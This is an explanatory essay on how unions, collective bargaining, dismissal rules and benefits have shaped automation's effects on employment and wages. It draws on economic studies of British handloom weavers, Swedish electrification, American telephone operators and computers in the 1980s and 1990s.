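# How labour institutions have shaped the effects of automation on jobs and pay, from the power loom to generative AI

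## How can a labour institution change what a new machine does to workers?

Automation is the use of machines or software, from the power looms of the Industrial Revolution to industrial robots and generative AI, for tasks that workers used to do. Its effects on jobs and pay have varied a great deal between countries, industries and periods. One possible reason is that labour institutions differ. These are the rules and bodies that govern hiring, pay, dismissal, training and income support, and they include unions, minimum wages, dismissal laws and unemployment benefits.

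Past automation has not, on the whole, left fewer people in work. *Technology and jobs* (Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos, 2022) reviewed 127 studies of industrialised economies since the 1980s and found more support for the ways technology creates jobs than for the way it destroys them. The review counted the studies on each side without pooling their estimates, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size. Low-skilled, production and manufacturing workers nevertheless lost out. Total employment can hold up even when many people lose a good job and never find another, and institutions might make a difference mostly for these people.

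### What automation does to the demand for labour

Most economists now analyse these gains and losses with a framework from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2019) sets out its simplest form, in which production is a range of tasks. A shirt requires design, yarn production, weaving, dyeing, bookkeeping and sales, and the firm gives each task either to workers or to capital, meaning machines and software. The tasks are ordered from N − 1 to N, with people's advantage over machines increasing towards N. Machines can do every task up to a point I, and only people can do the tasks beyond it. Automation raises I, while the invention of new tasks for people, such as programming or maintaining high-tech equipment, raises N.

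What employers spend on labour then follows from one line of arithmetic:

wage bill = value added × labour share

Automation lowers the labour share because machines take over some of the work (the displacement effect). It also raises value added because the firm can do those tasks more cheaply, and producing the extra output takes more labour in the tasks that workers still do (the productivity effect). In the simplest version of the model, each task keeps a fixed share of spending and the labour share is N − I. If automation cuts the labour share from 60% to 55%, value added has to grow by about 9% (60 ÷ 55 ≈ 1.09) to return the wage bill to its original level.

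Whether value added grows that much depends on how much the machine saves. A machine that is barely cheaper than the worker can displace as many people as one that saves far more, but it brings little growth. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example. The same machine saves more where labour is scarce and expensive, so it may raise the demand for labour in a high-wage economy and lower it in a low-wage one.

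New tasks raise both the labour share and value added. The same paper estimates that displacement in the United States reduced labour demand by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks increased it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement reduced it by 0.7% a year and new tasks added only 0.35%. The method assumes competitive markets and infers displacement from any fall in an industry's labour share that wages and the cost of capital cannot explain. If a union lost bargaining power and its members' share of income fell as a result, the method would count that fall as displacement.

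The newest version of the framework also assumes competitive labour markets, and one of its predictions doesn't match the data. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, compared 500 groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016. On standard values for how labour supply and demand respond, a 1% fall in demand for a group's labour should cut its hours by at most 0.5%. Their estimates centre on a cut of about 1.4%. They suspect that the assumption of competitive markets is at fault, and that bargaining and wages above the market level would explain at least part of the gap. This is still a conjecture, but it gives institutions a role in the theory.

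### The institutions and how to measure them

Collective bargaining is negotiation over pay and conditions between one or more unions and an employer or group of employers. It normally ends in a written agreement that binds both sides for a set period, according to the OECD's glossary (2021). Some agreements cover a single firm, while sectoral agreements cover an industry. In some countries the government can extend a sectoral agreement to firms that never signed it.

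Researchers use several easily confused measures to describe a bargaining system. Union density is the share of employees who are union members. Bargaining coverage is the share of employees whose pay a collective agreement sets, whether or not they are members. Coordination is the degree to which separate negotiations follow a common line. *Collective bargaining systems and workers' voice arrangements in OECD countries* (Cazes, Garnero and colleagues, 2019) uses another definition, the "degree to which minor players deliberately follow what major players decide". In Germany, for instance, one sector (usually export manufacturing) settles first and others use its agreement as a guide.

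| | Union density | Bargaining coverage | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10.0% | 11.2% | none |
| France | 10.1% | 98.0% | limited |
| Germany | 14.1% | 49.0% | strong |

The American figures are for 2025 and come from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026). Union density in France and Germany is the latest available figure from worker-participation.eu, a website on employee representation in Europe. Bargaining coverage in the two countries is for 2024 and comes from Eurofound's *Collective bargaining coverage rates in Member States with a national minimum wage* (2026). The coordination ratings are for 2018 and follow Cazes and colleagues.

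American and French employees are about equally likely to belong to a union, but collective agreements cover nearly every French employee and only one American in nine. The difference arises because French employers' associations sign agreements for whole industries and the state extends them. A study that measured institutions only by union density, the share of employees who belong to a union, would treat the two countries as similar. Coverage can also mislead, because a high rate may hide weak unions or agreements that have expired but still count in law, as the OECD warns in its 2025 brief *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage*. Average density in OECD countries halved from 30% in 1985 to 15% in 2023/24, and coverage fell from 47% to about a third.

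Other institutions affect individual jobs more directly. Employees of a workplace elect a works council, which has a legal right to be consulted and, on some matters, to block decisions. Employment protection laws limit dismissals and the use of temporary contracts. Public training and unemployment benefits matter mainly after a worker has lost a job.

### Where an institution can act

A labour institution can affect how much firms automate, which workers they keep, how firms and workers share the gains, and how fast displaced workers find new jobs.

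In theory, labour institutions can either increase or reduce automation. Part of a union member's wage may be a rent, which is pay above what the worker could earn elsewhere. In a hypothetical case, a worker earns €30 an hour, could earn €24 in another job, and a machine can do the work for €27. The firm saves €3 an hour by buying the machine, but the worker loses €6, so together they are €3 worse off. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that firms automate such jobs first, and that this reduces the productivity gain from automation and could cancel it. Whether high wages make automation more productive, as described earlier, depends on why they are high. If labour is scarce, the machine frees people whom other firms need, but if the wage includes a union premium, part of the firm's saving is only a transfer from its workers.

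Rules on dismissal could hold automation back. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots*, a study of German plants, reason that a works council makes the firm bear some of the cost of displacement, so that only machines that are better than so-so remain profitable. But dismissal rules could also encourage automation. Lewandowski and Szymczak (2024), in *Automation, Trade Unions and Atypical Employment*, discuss a theory in which firms keep employing people partly because they can adjust staff faster than machinery. Strict dismissal rules would weaken that reason.

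After installing a machine, a firm has to decide which workers to keep. Incumbents, who already have a job, and entrants, who want one, can have different interests in that decision. A firm that cannot easily dismiss workers will shrink by not hiring. Cazes and colleagues found little evidence that unions neglect outsiders in general, although economists have long suspected unions of favouring incumbents in this way. In Canada the union pay premium is larger for women, young workers and people in non-standard jobs.

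Unions and minimum wages tend to narrow pay gaps between workers, an effect called wage compression, and this can stop a firm from cutting the pay of people whose tasks a machine could do. Lewandowski and Szymczak suggest that automation can also affect contracts, because the threat of it alone weakens workers' bargaining position and lets firms offer temporary contracts where they once offered permanent ones. They count fixed-term work, part-time work of under 30 hours a week, and jobs with too few hours as atypical employment, but only when the worker wanted something else.

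For workers who do lose their jobs, much depends on how long they take to find another. Findeisen and colleagues found that in Germany, younger workers displaced by automation moved smoothly into new jobs, while older ones were more likely to stay unemployed. Training may shorten the search. Unemployment benefits let workers search for longer, which may lead to a better job or only to more months without work. Strict employment protection could lengthen the search, because employers are more cautious about hiring when they cannot easily dismiss workers.

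### An invented example

In an invented example, a plant with 100 workers installs machines that do the work of 20 people. Its product becomes cheaper, so it sells more, which creates work for 10. The plant now needs 90 people. Five workers leave each year through retirement or by choice.

Suppose first that the plant may dismiss workers at will. It dismisses 20 people, hires 10 from outside with the skills for the new work, and replaces those who leave. After two years it employs 90 people, of whom 20 are new. If the 20 it dismissed took six months on average to find other work, together they lost ten person-years of pay.

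Now suppose that a union agreement rules out dismissals and requires retraining. The plant moves 10 of the 20 workers into the new work and keeps the other 10 as surplus until departures bring the number down, which takes two years. It ends up with 90 employees, the same number as without the agreement. The agreement has prevented the 20 dismissals, but it has also removed the 20 vacancies that people from outside could have filled. The plant has also paid for training and for about ten person-years of work it did not need (a surplus that falls evenly from ten workers to none over two years). Had it foreseen these costs, it might have decided not to buy a so-so machine.

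In a third version, the workers have neither legal protection nor much bargaining power, and accept worse terms. The plant might keep all 100, spread the work of 90 over them, and cut everyone's hours and monthly pay by 10%. Its payroll would equal that of 90 people at full pay, and a researcher who counted only workers would see no effect. Or it might cut its workforce to 90 and put the people in the ten new jobs on fixed-term contracts, so that it could let them go when orders fell. Employment statistics would match those of the first plant, and only data on contracts would show the difference.

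### How researchers test for a moderating effect

Real plants differ in far more than their rules, so researchers turn to statistics. They look for a moderating effect, the amount by which an institution strengthens or weakens the effect of a technology on an outcome. The standard equation is:

outcome = b × technology + c × technology × institution + controls

At institution level z, one more unit of technology changes the outcome by b + cz. Suppose the outcome is employment, the institution is union density in per cent, b is −0.5 and c is +0.01 (invented numbers again). Each unit of technology then reduces employment by 0.4 points at a density of 10%, and by 0.1 points at 40%. At 60% the equation gives a gain of 0.1 points, but this relies on the assumption that the effect changes in a straight line with density, and it means little if few places in the data have a density that high. The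 controls should include the institution by itself, because otherwise c also includes whatever difference unions make where there are no robots.

Lewandowski and Szymczak divided the workers in each of 13 EU countries into 30 groups by age, sex and education, which gave 390 observations. For each group, they measured the change in the share of atypical employment between 2006 and 2018 and the exposure to robots, defined as the growth in industrial robots per worker. They adjusted robot exposure for the growth of each industry's output and for the group's share of routine tasks (tasks that follow explicit steps). The labour institution they studied was union density, which they measured for each group using a separate survey. They could therefore compare more and less unionised groups within the same country, where most laws are the same for everyone.

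Still, c is hard to interpret because nobody assigns institutions at random. Works councils are far more common in large German plants than in small ones, and large plants might have coped better with robots anyway. Findeisen and colleagues quote a survey of the field that attributes how little economists know about the effects of works councils to "a lack of sharp and exogenous variation". Institutions also occur together. In Denmark, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, union-linked bodies administer unemployment benefits, as the OECD notes, which is one reason so many people there join unions. A Nordic country with high union density therefore also differs from other countries in its income support, and the equation may attribute the effects of benefits to unions. A partial remedy is to substitute another institution in the equation, as Lewandowski and Szymczak do with employment protection, and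 see whether the result is the same.

Union density changes so slowly that the same two economists use survey data from 2008 and 2010 to stand in for 2006. When an institution barely changes, researchers can learn little by comparing outcomes before and after. A study may also cover only a dozen or so national systems, however many groups it has, so one unusual country can skew the result.

The effect of robots is also hard to isolate because firms may buy them in response to a boom or a labour shortage that itself affects jobs. To address this, researchers use an instrumental variable, an outside source of variation in robot adoption that should affect jobs only through that adoption. They then use only the part of robot adoption that this variable predicts.

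For each industry, Lewandowski and Szymczak use robot adoption in the country that adopted most, reasoning that the leader's pace reflects technical progress and not conditions elsewhere. The Netherlands led in four of the 16 industries but is also in their sample, so they ran a second version with Austria, Denmark, Finland and Slovenia, which are not. Both versions address why firms bought robots, but not why some workers have strong unions and others do not.

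## What happened to workers when power looms, electricity and automatic telephone exchanges arrived?

The power loom, the electric motor and the dial telephone arrived under very different labour institutions. British handloom weavers competed with the power loom when the law banned unions. Swedish workers began using electric motors while their unions were growing quickly. American telephone operators who lost their jobs to the dial telephone had no independent union and, for most of the period, no unemployment benefits.

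### British handloom weavers

Making cotton cloth takes two main steps, spinning raw cotton into yarn and weaving the yarn. Machines took over spinning first. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that the labour needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton fell from 2,000 hours in about 1780 to 300 hours in about 1795. More weavers were needed to use all this cheap yarn, because families still wove by hand at home. Weaving was easy to learn, and many former spinners took it up. Weavers prospered in the 1780s and 1790s, when they reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

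Then their pay collapsed. The figures below come from a series that the statistician George Henry Wood compiled in 1910 and from parliamentary reports of the time. Pay is in old pence (d), with 12 to the shilling and 240 to the pound.

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their average weekly pay | 240d | 99d |
| Cotton factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their average weekly pay | 121d | 124d |
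| Power looms | very few | 14,150 |

Weavers' pay fell by 59% in 14 years, and prices did not fall to make up for it. A parliamentary committee later calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds from 1818 to 1825, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

The number of weavers rose over the same period, so their incomes fell long before their numbers did. There were still 240,000 weavers in 1831, but the number then fell quickly, to 40,000 by 1850. Some historians think weavers stayed because they valued working at home and setting their own hours. But they also had few other jobs to go to, since cotton factories added only 36,000 jobs between 1806 and 1820.

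Acemoglu and Johnson link the collapse in handloom weavers' pay to the spread of the power loom, but the dates fit only in part. Near Colne in Lancashire, a weaving family's earnings fell from 52 shillings a week in 1814 to 27 shillings in 1816, the first years of peace after the Napoleonic Wars. That seems too fast for the power loom to explain, because there were so few of them and in its first decade it was hardly faster than a handloom. Even in 1820, factories employed only about 11,000 weavers, against 240,000 at handlooms. Overcrowding in a trade that anyone could enter probably contributed a lot to the early fall. The power loom then kept pay from recovering. By the mid-1820s it was up to seven and a half times as fast as a handloom, and by 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 power looms.

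Weavers had almost no legal means of resisting. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime for workers to join together to raise wages, and Parliament did not repeal them until 1824. Employers in the same district agreed not to hire workers who had quit a neighbouring firm, and the government did not enforce the law against these employers. Fewer than one man in ten could vote. A statute of 1563 had let magistrates set wages and required apprenticeships in many trades, but Parliament repealed the wage clauses in 1813 and the apprenticeship clauses in 1814.

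That repeal probably did not start the collapse, because piece rates for muslin at Bolton had been falling since 1800 and the old rules had not kept thousands of newcomers out of weaving. The ban on unions is a more plausible cause. Acemoglu and Johnson combine the economist David Ricardo's conclusion in 1821 that machinery could hurt workers with the historian E. P. Thompson's argument that factories shifted power to employers. They argue that workers gain from new technology only if it creates enough demand for labour and workers have the power to claim a share of the gains.

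Their best evidence that workers' lack of power held down pay comes from factory workers, whom the machines did not displace. Output per worker in the mills rose enormously, yet real pay there fell by about 10% between 1806 and 1820 and then barely grew until about 1850. With a union, these workers might have got more. But the mills could also hire plenty of women and children who would work for little, which would have held wages down even if workers had been free to bargain.

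The earlier history of spinning suggests that demand helped determine how workers fared. Spinners had no more political power than weavers, and machines destroyed their work even faster. After some riots in 1779 they stopped attacking the machines, because the growth of the trade, and of weaving in particular, gave them other work. Weavers had no similar neighbouring trade to move into.

Poor relief was the only income support. Under the Speenhamland system, parishes topped up the wages of poor labourers, usually in line with the price of bread. Allen (2009) writes in *Engels' pause* that this paid men to stay in the countryside and reduced migration to the towns. If so, workers in the cotton towns faced less competition, though relief may also have helped weavers stay in a disappearing trade.

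### How long did British wages stagnate?

The weavers were an extreme case, and economic historians still disagree about how ordinary British workers fared. Allen's paper is named after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of the English working class in 1845. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, but the average real wage rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage rose by 123%. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late 1700s to about half in the mid-1800s, while the share of profits doubled.

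Allen explains this with a model in which new technology raises the demand for capital. Capital is scarce at first, so profits rise. Workers save next to nothing, so new investment must come from profits and rents, and takes decades to catch up with the technology. Because capital and labour are poor substitutes for each other, wages lag behind output in the meantime. Allen set up the model with the income shares of 1770 and 1860, and it reproduced the turning point around 1840 although nothing in the set-up fixed that date.

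The model can explain the pause without including unions, combination laws or voting rights, although this doesn't prove they were irrelevant. The timing of the recovery also counts against a purely institutional explanation. Most historians agree that real wages were growing steadily by the late 1830s, but most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867, and unions did not have secure legal status until 1871.

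Estimates of how deep the pause was differ mainly because they use different price indexes. Estimates of money wages are very similar, and everyone agrees that real wages stagnated up to 1815. For 1815 to 1851, however, Gregory Clark finds that real wages grew by 51%, while Charles Feinstein finds 21% and Allen 25%. Much of the argument has been about bread's share of spending and its price. Clark's first index put bread and flour at 18.5% of a working family's spending, based partly on a political pamphlet from 1734, while Feinstein's put them at about 30%. Clark later moved close to Feinstein's figure, but the two sides still use different bread prices. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen, and find that weavers' pay collapsed whichever index they use.

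Crafts (2022) raises a more basic objection in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*. He accepts that workers' purchasing power lagged behind output per worker but finds that labour's share of income hardly changed. Both can be true if the things workers bought, such as food, became more expensive relative to the things they made. A mill owner could then pay the same share of revenue in wages as before, and the wages would still buy less bread. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, again describes average real wages as flat between 1770 and 1840, with rising inequality.

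The disagreement affects how much difference labour institutions could have made. If Allen is right, employers were keeping a growing share of income, and a strong union movement could in principle have won some of it back. Unions would have had much less to win if Crafts is right that productivity growth was modest.

### Electricity and strikes in Sweden

Sweden had no coal of its own but plenty of waterfalls, and electricity spread fast there. The share of parishes connected to a power grid rose from under 5% in 1906 to over 40% by 1916. Workers were organising at the same time. About 17% belonged to unions in the early twentieth century, which was high for the period, and the metalworkers won a national collective agreement in 1905. Sweden was also one of the most strike-prone countries in the industrial world.

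In *More Power to the People*, Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo (2021) used data on 2,470 parishes to study whether electricity caused some of these strikes. Power companies may have gone first to places where industry was already booming or workers were already restless, so the economists relied on the geography of hydropower. The Swedish state built large plants at big waterfalls at Olidan in the west and Älvkarleby in the east, and planned from early on to join them with a main line. Parishes between the two plants could therefore get power early simply because of where they lay.

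The study compares the change in strikes in these 192 parishes after connection with the change in other parishes over the same years (difference-in-differences). In 1900 the two groups had workforces of similar size and no statistically significant difference in strikes, and strikes were not already rising faster in the parishes that would later get the line. Excluding the parishes next to the power stations, where construction itself might have affected the local economy, gave similar results.

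Connection to the line raised the number of strikes plus one by about 11%. Adding one allows the calculation to include parishes that had no strikes. For a parish with the average of about 0.3 strikes in a four-year period, the increase would be roughly 0.15 strikes.

Molinder and colleagues call a strike offensive if it was for higher pay and defensive if it was against pay cuts or layoffs. Workers whose jobs are about to disappear have good reason to strike but little chance of winning, because their employer is planning to do without them. Workers in growing demand are hard to replace, and an employer with expensive new machinery loses more each day the machinery stands idle. If the extra strikes had been resistance to machines, they should have been mostly defensive and concentrated where electricity destroyed jobs.

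In parishes connected to electricity, offensive strikes rose by almost 10% and defensive ones by about 3%. The workforce there grew by about 11%, and jobs moved from farming, where electric motors could replace labourers at tasks such as threshing, to industry and services. The increase in strikes was significant only outside farming and was concentrated in parishes that were already industrial. Only two of the recorded strikes might have been attempts to block new technology.

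I would put less weight on some of these contrasts than on others.

When the study splits strikes by sector, its estimates for offensive and defensive strikes are too imprecise to tell apart. Farm labourers had no lasting national union until 1918, so they may have had grievances but stayed at work because they lacked an organisation. A larger workforce also has more potential strikers, but the number of strikers rose by about 42%, far more than the workforce did.

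Swedish unions could still be defeated during electrification. In 1909 more than 300,000 workers lost a general strike and lockout, and many unions took years to recover. Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo (2019), an earlier version of the study, counts 1,118 strikes in 1906–1910, 528 in the five years after the defeat, and 2,336 in 1916–1920, two-thirds of them for higher pay. These records show what workers demanded, not what they got. The study also does not compare parishes with strong and weak unions, so it does not estimate whether union strength changed the effects of electrification.

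### American telephone operators

In 1920 about 2% of working women in the United States were telephone operators, who connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Mechanical switches let callers dial local numbers themselves. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T, then the country's largest employer, installed these switches in over half of the American telephone network.

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) covers 2,845 towns and cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which switched to dial service by 1940. The switch usually took a few minutes and affected a whole town at once. Bigger places tended to switch first, but the timing was often a matter of chance. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not switch until 1939.

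The economists followed the operators from one census to the next, which was difficult because most women changed their names when they married. They used family trees that amateur genealogists had put online to trace about 27,000 operators over ten years. They compared these operators with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods, in places with and without the new equipment.

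Women who were operators before the change did worse. Ten years later they were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than they would otherwise have been, and about 4 points less likely to be working at all. Among those over 25, for whom the job was more often a career, the fall in employment was about 7 points. Operators who still had a job tended to be in occupations that paid 5% to 6% less. (This is the typical pay of the occupation, since the census did not ask about individual earnings until 1940, so it misses any pay cut within an occupation.)

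Women who came of age later were much less affected. The number of young operators fell by 50% to 80%, but the share of young women in work did not measurably change. More of them became typists, secretaries and waitresses. The employment estimate is imprecise, and it provides only marginal evidence against a fall in employment as large as the number of operator jobs lost. The later cohorts also worked in occupations that paid about 1% less on average, and 2% less for those aged 16 to 20.

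Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for the young women the telephone company no longer hired. Much of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The automatic switches raised productivity only slightly, which made them close to what Acemoglu and Restrepo call a so-so technology, so the new jobs had to come from elsewhere. There were fewer such jobs in manufacturing towns and during the Great Depression, and there the losses outweighed the gains.

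Operators had little protection. In the early 1920s, company unions set up by employers had replaced the operators' independent unions, so nobody could bargain over the new equipment as dockers later did over mechanisation in the ports. There was no federal law on unemployment insurance until 1935. Telephone companies did ask local businesses to hire displaced operators. In a government survey of 78 of these women, 18 were back with the telephone company a year later and 33 had found work in other industries, many after being unemployed and at lower pay.

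A rule against dismissals might not have cost AT&T much. Up to 40% of operators left each year, and a changeover took two to three years to prepare. At that rate, between 22% and 36% of the original staff would have remained by the changeover, about as many as the company still needed. The switchboards needed a full staff until then, so AT&T would have had to fill the gaps with temporary operators, and those women would have lost their jobs instead. But the rule would have protected the permanent operators who had stayed longest, who suffered most from the change.

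### Were the differences due to institutions or to demand?

Comparing the three countries does not show that unions made the difference, because demand for labour and the machines themselves also differed. Swedish industrial workers, who had unions, pressed for better terms while electricity was creating jobs in their industry. British weavers had no unions and sank into poverty, but there was also no booming trade to take them in. An electric motor could drive almost any equipment and helped firms to expand, while a telephone switch did one task and replaced the person who used to do it.

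The American case helps a little to separate the two explanations, because young women there had good demand for their labour but hardly any protection. Demand was enough for those who had not yet started work, but not for women who had already spent years at a switchboard. This suggests that institutions matter most for workers already in the job, although without a similar group of protected operators it is impossible to say how much a union or a dismissal law would have helped.

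None of the three cases covers a strong union whose members faced falling demand for their work. Swedish farm labourers and the weavers both faced falling demand, but the labourers' unions were weak and the weavers' were illegal. The outcomes are also hard to compare, because the British evidence covers earnings, the Swedish evidence covers strikes and the American evidence covers later jobs. A Swedish metalworker who struck for higher pay in 1917 may have been better off than a displaced operator in Lawrence, but strike records alone are not enough to tell.

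## Did wage-setting rules decide how computers affected pay and jobs?

Computers spread through the offices and factories of all rich countries at about the same time, so economists could compare workers who faced similar machines under very different labour institutions. In the 1990s many of them thought computers had reduced the demand for less skilled workers everywhere. In their view, these workers' pay fell in the United States, which raised inequality. In continental Europe, unions and minimum wages kept their pay up, so they lost their jobs instead. Some economists call this the Krugman hypothesis, after Paul Krugman, who helped to popularise it.

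The idea that computers favoured skilled workers came mainly from American data. According to the Princeton economist Krueger, college graduates earned 38% more than high school graduates in 1979 and 55% more by the late 1980s. He found that people who used a computer at work earned 10% to 15% more than similar people who did not, and estimated that the spread of computers explained a third to a half of the rise in the return to education. A decade later, in *Technical Change, Inequality, and the Labor Market*, Acemoglu (2002) described a consensus that new technology favoured skilled workers and increased inequality.

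However, *Computers and the Wage Structure*, a Levy Institute working paper, describes Krueger's study as almost the only direct evidence that computers had changed relative pay. In 1997, John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke found that German workers who used computers earned a similar premium, but so did those who used pencils or sat down at work. Employers may have given computers to people who would have earned more anyway.

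### One shock with two outcomes

An invented example illustrates the hypothesis. A country has 100 less skilled workers, all of whom will work at any wage. Employers want to hire 200 − 10w of them at an hourly wage of w euros, so everyone has a job at €10. Computers then take over some of their tasks, and employers want 20 fewer workers at every wage, or 180 − 10w.

| | Hourly wage | Employed | Unemployed |
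|---|---|---|---|
| Before computers | €10 | 100 | 0 |
| After, if pay can fall freely | €8 | 100 | 0 |
| After, if pay can fall only to €9 | €9 | 90 | 10 |
| After, if pay cannot fall | €10 | 80 | 20 |

If skilled workers earn €20 throughout, they earn twice as much as the less skilled before the change. That ratio rises to two and a half where pay is flexible and stays at two where it is rigid, but with rigid pay a fifth of the less skilled have no wage.

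If the hypothesis is right, the pay of less skilled workers should fall further in flexible countries, and their employment should fall further in rigid ones. The employment prediction is about less skilled workers relative to skilled workers in the same country. A high national unemployment rate does not confirm it, because a recession or high interest rates could put both groups out of work.

### The United States, Canada and France in the 1980s

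In *Changes in the Relative Structure of Wages and Employment*, Card, Kramarz and Lemieux (1996) tested both predictions. They grouped workers in the United States, Canada and France by age and education, and compared how each group's wages and employment rate changed over the 1980s. They argued that the forces that had cut the pay of less skilled Americans also affected similar workers in Canada and France.

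Canada's institutions lie between those of the United States and continental Europe (Green and Sand 2013, *Has the Canadian Labour Market Polarized*), so if wage-setting rules mattered, Canadian results should fall between theirs.

Wage-setting rules did decide how computers affected pay. The relative wages of less skilled workers fell most in the United States, somewhat less in Canada and not at all in France. The second prediction was that less skilled workers in France would lose far more jobs, relative to skilled workers, than their American counterparts. Card and colleagues found little evidence of any such difference. In the 1999 journal version of the paper, they concluded that there was "little support" for the hypothesis.

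This result is among the strongest evidence against the view that equal wages reduced employment in Europe, because it compares groups within each country. But it covers only three countries and one decade, and France is the only one with rigid wages. The French government may also have supported the employment of less skilled people in other ways, such as by hiring them itself.

If the result is right, something in the simple example must be wrong. Employers may have been paying less skilled workers less than they were worth to the firm. If a worker brings in €12 an hour and earns €10, the employer has no reason to dismiss the worker when a computer reduces that €12 to €10.50. A wage floor of €10 then protects pay at the expense of profit. Alternatively, demand for less skilled workers may have fallen less in France than in the United States, even though both countries had access to the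 same computers.

### Did institutions magnify the rise in European unemployment?

A wider debate concerned total unemployment. Blanchard and Wolfers (1999), in *The Role of Shocks and Institutions in the Rise of European Unemployment*, studied 20 OECD countries from 1960 onwards. They began by noting that economic shocks can explain why unemployment rose, but were too similar across countries to explain why it rose so much more in some than in others. Institutions can explain these differences, but many of them already existed in the 1960s, when European unemployment was very low.

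They argued that institutions magnify shocks. Where dismissal rules are strict and benefits generous, people who lose their jobs may take longer to find new ones. After a year or two, employers may no longer consider them, so they stop competing for jobs and no longer hold down the pay of people in work. In this way a temporary shock can leave a lasting rise in unemployment.

The first test assumes that all countries suffered the same unobserved shocks:

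unemployment = country's own level + common shock × (1 + b₁ × institution₁ + b₂ × institution₂ + …)

Each institution is measured as a difference from the average, so the bracket equals 1 in a country with average institutions. In such a country, unemployment would have risen by 7.2 percentage points since 1960, according to *A shocking error* (1999), an *Economist* article on the study. Bertola (2016), in *European Unemployment Revisited*, reran the regressions on the original data. In his version, if unemployment benefits replace ten percentage points more of a worker's earnings than average, the bracket rises to about 1.2, and unemployment would have risen by about 8.5 points.

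The estimated rise in unemployment was twice as big under the strictest employment protection as under the laxest, and nearly five times as big under the most generous benefits as under the least generous. Bertola's coefficients show that coordinated bargaining made the rise smaller (the *Economist* article mistakenly reports the opposite). Strong unions did not have to mean high unemployment, because a union that bargains for much of the economy has a reason to accept lower pay after a shock, when its own members would bear much of any rise in unemployment.

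In the second test Blanchard and Wolfers measured three shocks directly, and again found that institutions magnified them:

- Annual productivity growth slowed from about 5% to about 2%, which added 1.3 points to unemployment.
- Where real interest rates rose by five points, they added about three points.
- A fall of a tenth in labour's share of GDP in France and Spain added around two points.

None of these is a measure of computers. The third comes closest, but automation is only one reason why labour's share may fall. The study therefore supports the idea that institutions can magnify a shock, but it provides little evidence on whether they magnified the effects of computers.

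Even the general finding has weakened with time. Bertola extended the data to 2015, and in the more recent part of the sample the effects of employment protection and of the length of benefits were no longer statistically significant. The generosity of benefits and coordination still mattered in the version with unobserved shocks. In the version with measured shocks, slower productivity growth now appeared to reduce unemployment, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The data cover 20 countries, which is few for separating the effects of eight institutions and three shocks, and Bertola warns that results of this kind can depend on a single country, a problem Blanchard and Wolfers had also discussed.

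Nickell, Nunziata and Ochel (2005), in *Unemployment in the OECD Since the 1960s*, argued that large changes in institutions since the 1960s explained the broad movements in unemployment by themselves. Once they had included these changes, interactions between average institutions and shocks added nothing significant. In France, for instance, benefits in the first year of unemployment rose from 48% of previous earnings in the early 1960s to 61% in the 1980s. But in West Germany they fell from 43% to 38%, and unemployment rose there too.

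The figures that Nickell and colleagues collected are also awkward for the simple contrast between a flexible America and a rigid Europe:

| | Unemployment 1960–64 | 1980–87 | 1988–95 | 1996–99 | Bargaining coverage, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.5% | 7.6% | 6.1% | 4.8% | 17% |
| Canada | 5.5% | 9.7% | 9.5% | 8.7% | 36% |
| France | 1.5% | 8.9% | 10.5% | 11.9% | 95% |
| West Germany | 0.8% | 6.1% | 5.6% | 7.1% | 92% |
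| Netherlands | 0.9% | 10.0% | 7.2% | 4.7% | 85% |
| Sweden | 1.2% | 2.3% | 5.1% | 8.7% | 89% |

West Germany, where collective agreements covered nine in ten workers, had lower unemployment than the United States until the mid-1990s. Canada had higher unemployment than France in the 1980s. Dutch unemployment fell by more than half between the 1980s and the late 1990s, although benefits stayed generous. Blanchard himself cited the Dutch case in *Explaining European Unemployment* (2004), where he saw no obvious relationship between a country's social protection and its unemployment rate.

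### Did wage compression change the technology?

All of these tests assume that technology arrives from outside and is the same everywhere. Acemoglu questioned this in *Cross-Country Inequality Trends* (2003). At the time, the popular explanations for why inequality had risen less in continental Europe than in the United States were that the supply of skilled workers had grown faster in Europe and that European institutions had stopped pay gaps from widening. He concluded that both helped explain the difference but were not enough. The demand for skill also seemed to have grown at different rates in different countries. He theorised that wage compression had led European firms to choose different technology.

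In another invented example, a less skilled worker produces €20 an hour, and bargaining gives the worker half, so the wage is €10. New equipment would raise output to €24 an hour but cost the firm €3 an hour. The worker would still get half, so the wage would rise to €12. The firm's own share would also rise by €2, which is less than the equipment costs, so the firm would not buy it.

Now suppose a collective agreement sets a minimum of €13. The worker earns €13 without the equipment and €13 with it, because half of €24 is still below the minimum. The firm keeps the whole €4 and buys the equipment. A skilled worker who earns far more than the minimum would still share in any gain, so the firm has a stronger reason than before to spend its money on making less skilled workers productive. (The same reasoning can explain why firms pay for training.)

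The theory could explain what Card and colleagues found. If French firms responded to high minimum pay by making less skilled workers more productive, demand for these workers would have fallen less than in the United States, and they could have kept both their pay and their jobs. Computers are flexible enough to make this possible. In *Technology and Inequality*, a survey from the same year, Acemoglu points out that microchips can help unskilled workers through scanners, just as they help skilled workers through personal computers.

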